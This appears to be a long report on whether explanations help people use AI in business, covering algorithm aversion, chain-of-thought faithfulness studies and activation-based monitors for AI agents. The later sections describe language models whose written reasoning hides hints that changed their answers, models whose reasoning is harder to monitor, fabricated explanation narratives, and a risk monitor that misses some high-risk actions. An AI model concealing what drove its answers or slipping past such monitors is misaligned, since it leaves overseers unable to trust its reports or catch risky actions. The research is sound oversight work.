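If individual scores typically varied by 10 percentage points, AI advice with explanations would raise accuracy by about 5 points compared with no help, and less than 1 of those points would come from the explanations. The effect of 0.05 in the most reliable studies could easily be due to chance. Weaker studies found larger effects, which suggests that even the overall estimate of 0.09 is too high. Haag also found no significant differences between types of explanation, with counterfactuals scoring −0.02.

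Averages can hide cases where explanations help. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) randomly assigned 4,302 people to classify medical reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with predictions alone, or with predictions and explanations. Explanations improved performance. They may work unusually well for medical reports because a layperson can check the highlighted words against the text, whereas a loan officer can't check a SHAP value that way.

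Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone ($g$ = −0.35). The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI, so the problem has persisted despite a large improvement in the technology.

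In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, a more encouraging result than Haag's. But the researchers compared experiments that provided explanations with others that didn't, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. They call the finding exploratory. They also excluded simple predictive models, so their results provide little evidence about credit scoring. Haag's result is the better guide there, because it comes from comparing people who saw the same kind of advice with and without explanations.

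### Why people abandon a good model

People can also rely on a model too little, sometimes because they have seen it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2014), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some people watch a statistical model make forecasts before choosing between it and a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who had made the same mistake.

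Good results may not be enough to win a company's staff over to a model. Suppose a model misjudges 10 orders in 100 and an employee misjudges 15. The model is more accurate, but staff can remember its 10 mistakes and may forgive their colleague's 15 more easily.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect model's. People were much more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they did better as a result. How much they could adjust the forecasts made little difference, so people seemed to want some control but not necessarily much.

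A limit on adjustments also limits the harm they can do. If $m$ is a model's forecast, $a$ the actual result and $d$ the adjustment, then

$$|m+d-a|\le|m-a|+|d|$$

Suppose a model's sales forecasts are wrong by 10 units on average, and an employee's by 15. If the employee may change the model's forecast by at most 2 units, the average error can't exceed 12, even if every change is a mistake. The company loses at most 2 units of accuracy, instead of the 5 it would lose if the employee ignored the model.

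The philosophers Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue for interpretable models in medicine on the grounds that doctors may prefer them, and a more accurate model that doctors refuse to use won't help any patients. The argument is sound wherever staff reject black boxes, as the carmaker's cost experts usually did when they had a choice. But the allocators at Tapestry preferred the black box, and people in the forecasting experiments used the model more without being given any explanations. A company whose staff distrust a model can therefore try other ways to encourage its use before giving up accuracy.

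### What the public says it wants

The people a model is used to judge usually have no say in choosing it. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. When asked only about explanations, a representative US sample rated their importance at 3.70 out of 5 on average, across uses that ranged from parole decisions to organising photos. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce. Their ratings fell only slightly as the AI's accuracy rose from 60% to 90%.

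People answered differently when they had to choose between accuracy and explainability. In the largest study, 1,344 Americans moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high, even though high stakes also made explanations seem more important.

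The average lean was small, about a quarter of the typical spread of the answers, so many people must have leaned the other way. The slider also offered a choice that no company faces, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it explains itself. The answers therefore don't show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues also note that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

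Still, the study is a warning about surveys that ask only whether people want explanations. Nearly everyone does when they cost nothing.

### Contesting, auditing and repair

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments test the wrong use of them. Most measure whether explanations help a person make a better decision about a particular case. Companies also need explanations so that applicants can contest decisions, validators can audit models and builders can repair them.

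Applicants can contest a model's decision without judging whether the model is accurate. If a lender says it refused someone because of a missed payment, and the person never missed one, they can send proof and ask for a new decision. An explanation that failed to make loan officers more accurate could still help applicants contest decisions, provided it was faithful to the model.

Fixing a model can do far more good than improving individual decisions. Suppose a fault affects 1% of the 100,000 applications a lender receives each year. A loan officer who relied on explanations would have to notice the fault in 1,000 cases, but a builder who finds it once can correct all of them. Explanations may therefore be worthwhile even if they expose a fault only occasionally.

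The evidence for this reply is mostly examples, such as the text classifier that relied on message headers and the facial-expression software that relied on the wrong part of the face. These examples show that explanations can reveal faults, but not how often they do. Controlled tests are less encouraging. Data scientists who used explanation tools missed most of the faults that researchers had planted. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a study of clinicians, cites work in which explanations were ineffective at finding spurious correlations, patterns that a model has learned from irrelevant features of its data.

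The apartment experiments offer better support, but only for short, readable models. People who saw the two-input model could predict its output more accurately than anyone else, while those who saw all eight weights found this much harder. A validator who can predict a model's output can work out where it will fail before it does. The case for interpretability is therefore stronger for audits than for everyday decisions, but the auditor has to be looking for faults, which the participants who missed the bathroom problem were not doing.

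### Other reasons to trust a model

People rely on many things they can't explain because they have seen them work. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* cites researchers who want hospitals to focus on rigorously testing AI, both on their own data and on data from elsewhere, as "a more direct means" of achieving what people want from explanations. They have a good case when the question is whether a model is usually right, because a test on thousands of past applications measures how often it is right and an explanation doesn't.

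Tests are less effective at finding rare faults. If a company checks $n$ randomly chosen outputs and finds no serious error, it can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below about $3/n$, which is 1% for 300 checks. To be equally confident that a fault affects fewer than one case in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 checks without a failure. A validator who can read the whole model might find the same fault in an afternoon.

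How soon the results arrive also matters. A retailer learns within weeks whether it sent too many coats to a store, so it can judge a stock model by its record. A mortgage lender may wait years for defaults, and by then the economy may have changed. By monitoring a model, the lender will eventually find out that it has stopped working, but only after making some bad loans. The lender therefore has more reason than the retailer to choose a model it can inspect in advance.

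A record also has to reach staff in a form they can use. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, studied managers at the fashion retailer Zara who received price recommendations for clearance sales. According to IESE Insight, which summarises the research, most managers overruled the system more often when they had too many recommendations to check. Zara then gave them easier-to-interpret feedback on the revenue they had earned. Managers followed the system more afterwards, especially those who had overruled it most. They needed to understand the results of their decisions, which Zara could show them without simplifying the model.

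For individual cases, a confidence score may be the most useful alternative. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, it improved people's accuracy as much as an explanation did, and it takes a second to read. The score has to be accurate, meaning that the model should be right in about 90% of the cases where its score is 90%. Neural networks often give inaccurate scores, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct theirs before using them. A confidence score can also help a company divide the work, with the model handling clear cases and staff handling doubtful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when they split a task, although this was another comparison between different experiments.

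A company that already shows explanations to its staff can test whether the explanations help. It could mix past cases with known outcomes into the normal workload, show explanations to a randomly chosen half of the staff, and count how often each half follows the model's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. If the staff who see explanations follow more of both, the explanations are making the model more persuasive without making staff better at telling right advice from wrong.

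## Does the trade-off still apply to large language models?

For open-ended language work, a company usually can't trade accuracy for interpretability, because no interpretable model can do the job. A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies use these models to summarise contracts, answer questions about policies and draft letters, none of which a scorecard or GAM can do. The company can use the black box, limit its role or do without it.

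Companies still face the choice between accuracy and interpretability when a task has a fixed set of answers. A bank sorting complaints into ten categories can train a logistic regression on the words in past complaints and compare it with a language model on the same cases. If the interpretable model is nearly as accurate, the bank can decide whether the difference matters.

Limiting the role of a language model can keep the final decision readable. For example, a lender could use one to find an applicant's income in their payslips, then use a scorecard to make the decision. Staff can check the figure against the payslips and follow every later step. But errors by the language model can still distort the score. On the invented scorecard from earlier, misreading an income of £18,000 as £28,000 would add 25 points.

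### What counts as accurate

A credit model's accuracy is easy to define because each borrower eventually repays or defaults. A contract has no single correct summary, so a company can't calculate an AUC. It can check instead whether the summary agrees with the contract, which is roughly what the people who worked on document tools told Evite and colleagues they meant by accuracy. That takes at least two measures:

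$$\text{support}=\frac{\text{statements that the source backs}}{\text{all statements in the answer}}\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\text{required facts in the answer}}{\text{all required facts in the source}}$$

A summary of a loan contract might make 20 statements, 19 of them correct, which gives it 95% support. But if it mentions only three of the five events that let the bank demand early repayment, its coverage of those events is 60%. A model can often improve its support by writing less, so a company that measures only support may get summaries that leave out important things. An answer can also be fully supported by a policy document that is two years out of date.

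### Sources, logs and human approval

Many companies connect a language model to their own documents. Software finds passages relevant to a question and passes them to the model, which can then cite them. Evite and colleagues mention early research suggesting that this makes answers about financial statements and policies more accurate and increases users' trust.

An employee can check a citation without knowing anything about the model, but the citation doesn't show why the model used the cited passage and ignored an exception two pages later. This matters little if someone asks how many days a customer has to return a product, but much more if the model recommends rejecting an insurance claim, because that recommendation depends on how the model weighed several passages.

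Logs are more important for AI agents, which complete a task through a series of actions such as searching a database or sending a message. A log records those actions, so a company can reconstruct what happened. But Tatsat and Shater (2026), quantitative analysts at Barclays, point out in *Beyond the Black Box* that a log shows an action only after the agent has taken it, which is too late to stop a trade.

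A company can also require a person to approve each output. This is practical for a letter but not for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day. If an agent took 5,000 actions a day and each took two minutes to check, the company would need about 21 full-time checkers. Banking Exchange reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks it is "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person for every action. According to Computer Weekly, Breeden said that trading firms were using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Even when a person checks, the experiments on reliance give little reason to think that an explanation will help them spot a bad recommendation.

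### Do a model's stated reasons match what drove its answer?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. This may appeal to business users because the reasons come in ordinary sentences that they could paste into a file note. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer, but nothing guarantees that the reasoning describes the computation behind the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness by comparing the factors that an explanation implies were influential with those that really were.

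Researchers often test this by planting a factor themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 reasoning models whose weights are public:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the hint as an influence.
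4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relationship to their size. It also depended on the kind of hint:

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
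| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

The expert's opinion is probably the hint most relevant to office work. An employee who asks a model to compare three suppliers might mention that the director likes the second one. If the model then ranks that supplier first, its stated reasoning may include only price and quality, even if the director's preference affected the ranking.

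These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which Young set out to extend, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests the rate was higher because the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the standard for acknowledging a hint was looser. Young also scored the same answers with a second method, which counted certain key phrases as proof of acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of language models. The overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for expert hints rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Reasoning can easily mention the professor without stating that the professor's view decided the answer. A company that uses a language model to grade its summaries has a similar problem, because a different grader might produce a very different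 score.

The final answer is even less informative than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks models suppress the information, although a short answer may just leave out most of what came before it. Either way, staff who are shown only the final answer don't see the more informative text.

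Reasoning seems to be more reliable when a model needs it to solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that supports this, but also research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests that remove a model's reasoning, insert mistakes into it or replace it with filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning.

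A company can run a simpler test without seeing inside the model. In the supplier example, it can delete the remark about the director and ask again several times. If the ranking usually changes, the remark mattered, regardless of the model's stated reasoning. Matton and colleagues do something similar on a larger scale, using a second language model to write realistic versions of a question with one fact changed. This method is much like a counterfactual explanation for a loan decision.

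Young's results may be too optimistic for the newest models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Companies may therefore have less written evidence of how a more capable model reached an answer.

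### Turning SHAP values into sentences

Some financial firms use a language model only to explain a separate predictive model. Evite and colleagues describe experiments in which a language model turns SHAP values into plain text for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers. Although the language model doesn't decide anything, its explanations can be wrong in two ways. The text may misrepresent the SHAP values, or it may report them accurately when they themselves misrepresent the predictive model.

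Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested the second step. They trained random forests on four data sets about credit, employment, school results and law students. For each data set they took 100 people with unfavourable predictions and gave five language models the person's details and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. Each model wrote an explanation of up to 250 words. The researchers then compared these explanations with the original figures:

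| Language model | Input's value correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

A wrong direction is the most serious of these errors because it turns a point in someone's favour into a reason for refusal. Each explanation covers about three inputs, and any of them could be given the wrong direction. If these errors were independent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get every direction right in about 96% of explanations, and GPT-4o mini in only 36%. All five models are older than the best available in December 2026, but a firm that writes thousands of letters may well choose a small, cheap model.

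Most of the mistakes about direction sounded sensible. In 86% of them, the language model presented a favourable fact as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the German credit data, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly, presumably because people would expect the opposite. A loan officer would probably miss the mistake for the same reason. An American lender that sent such a letter would be giving an inaccurate reason, which Regulation B does not allow.

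The models made things up when they had nothing suitable to report. For a third of the students, all three main inputs pointed towards passing. Two models still described some of these inputs as problems, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

A lender could probably prevent many of these errors by giving the language model only the inputs that raised the risk, as it would when choosing reason codes. Van den Bulck and colleagues did not test this. They ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values, so the language models received inputs that lowered the risk along with those that raised it.

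The errors also affected some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important input right for 70% of men but only 37% of women. The predictive model treated one to five years of experience as favourable, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range. Hiding an employee's sex from GPT-4o mini would not have fixed the problem, because the experience triggered the error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences of this kind.

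When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of law school applicants, 38% of its explanations for non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no part, compared with 12% for white applicants. These statements took up space, and non-white applicants received less information about the rest of their application than when the researchers withheld race.

Developers have started to add automatic checks. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a second language model extracts each input's value, direction and rank from the text. The system compares them with the SHAP figures and sends any mistakes back for correction. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) describes a system that checks every claim against recorded evidence. The checker can also be wrong. In their study, Van den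 Bulck and colleagues used a language model to extract the claims, and 94 of the 100 results they inspected by hand were fully correct.

None of these checks can detect an error in the SHAP values. A GAM would avoid such errors because it gives each feature's exact contribution. A firm can avoid errors in the written narrative by using fixed phrases, as lenders already do for reason codes. Fixed phrases are duller to read, and Van den Bulck and colleagues cite research in which people preferred written narratives to SHAP charts and found them easier to understand. For a formal refusal, fixed phrases seem the better choice because accuracy matters more than style.

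### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how they lead to an output. In principle, researchers who use it don't have to rely on what the model writes about itself.

The main obstacle is that a language model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, an earlier paper on language models in finance, explain how a sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. This is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of internal numbers $x$ as a much longer list $h$, in which most entries are zero, and then uses $h$ to reconstruct the original as $x'$. Its training minimises

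$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using too many entries. Ideally, each entry, or feature, stands for one concept, such as passwords. Raising $\alpha$ leaves fewer features for a person to read but usually makes the reconstruction worse, so the method has its own trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

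Financial firms have mostly used these techniques in research. Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, studied how GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model, processed text about possible violations of fair-lending law. Tatsat and Shater wrote in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability was not yet widely adopted.

In October 2026, Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, reported on a "research setup" that warns when an agent is about to do something risky. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, a podcast from the same month, interviewed the two quants about their monitoring method. Their paper from May 2026 describes a method of this kind:

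1. Just before the agent acts, software records the internal numbers from several layers of its language model.
2. Sparse autoencoders turn these numbers into features.
3. One small logistic model uses the features to estimate whether the agent needs a tool, such as a database search. Another estimates whether its next action is of low, medium or high risk.
4. The company can then allow the action, block it or send it to a person for approval.

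Tatsat and Shater tested the method on recorded tasks with two models whose weights are public, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The first estimate was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. The risk estimate was right 90.3% of the time for GPT-OSS, but 876 of the 987 actions were low-risk, so a monitor that rated every action low-risk would have been right 88.8% of the time. That monitor would have missed all 69 high-risk actions, while the tested one caught 49 and rated 17 of the other 20 as low-risk. If a bank's staff reviewed only the flagged actions, they would have much less work but would miss those 20 high-risk actions.

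A simpler monitor that used the internal numbers without the autoencoder was more accurate on the same kind of tasks. Tatsat and Shater kept the less accurate monitor with the autoencoder because it lets an auditor see which features triggered a warning. The trade-off therefore now applies to the choice of monitor rather than the choice of language model, and a company again has two workable options to compare.

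It isn't clear how much an auditor would gain from the features. Some of the labels for the risk estimate are helpful, such as "usernames, passwords, authentication". But one of the top features for tool use in Gemma is labeled "punctuation, numbers, list sequences", which would not help anyone investigate a mistake. A language model wrote these labels, so they may also be wrong. The logistic models use between 200 and 2,000 features each, far too many for a person to follow. The researchers could often change the GPT-OSS monitor's estimate by removing ten features, which shows what the monitor depends on, but they acknowledge that it doesn't prove those features caused the agent's action.

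AI developers have more access to their models than any bank does, but they have lowered their ambitions for explaining them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving practical problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic uses them in monitors for its own models. However, the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

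A bank would have even more reason for caution. It can record a model's internal numbers only if it runs the model itself or the vendor gives it access, and firms already know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. A bank that rents a language model over the internet will usually have to check the outputs itself and rely on the vendor to monitor the internal numbers.
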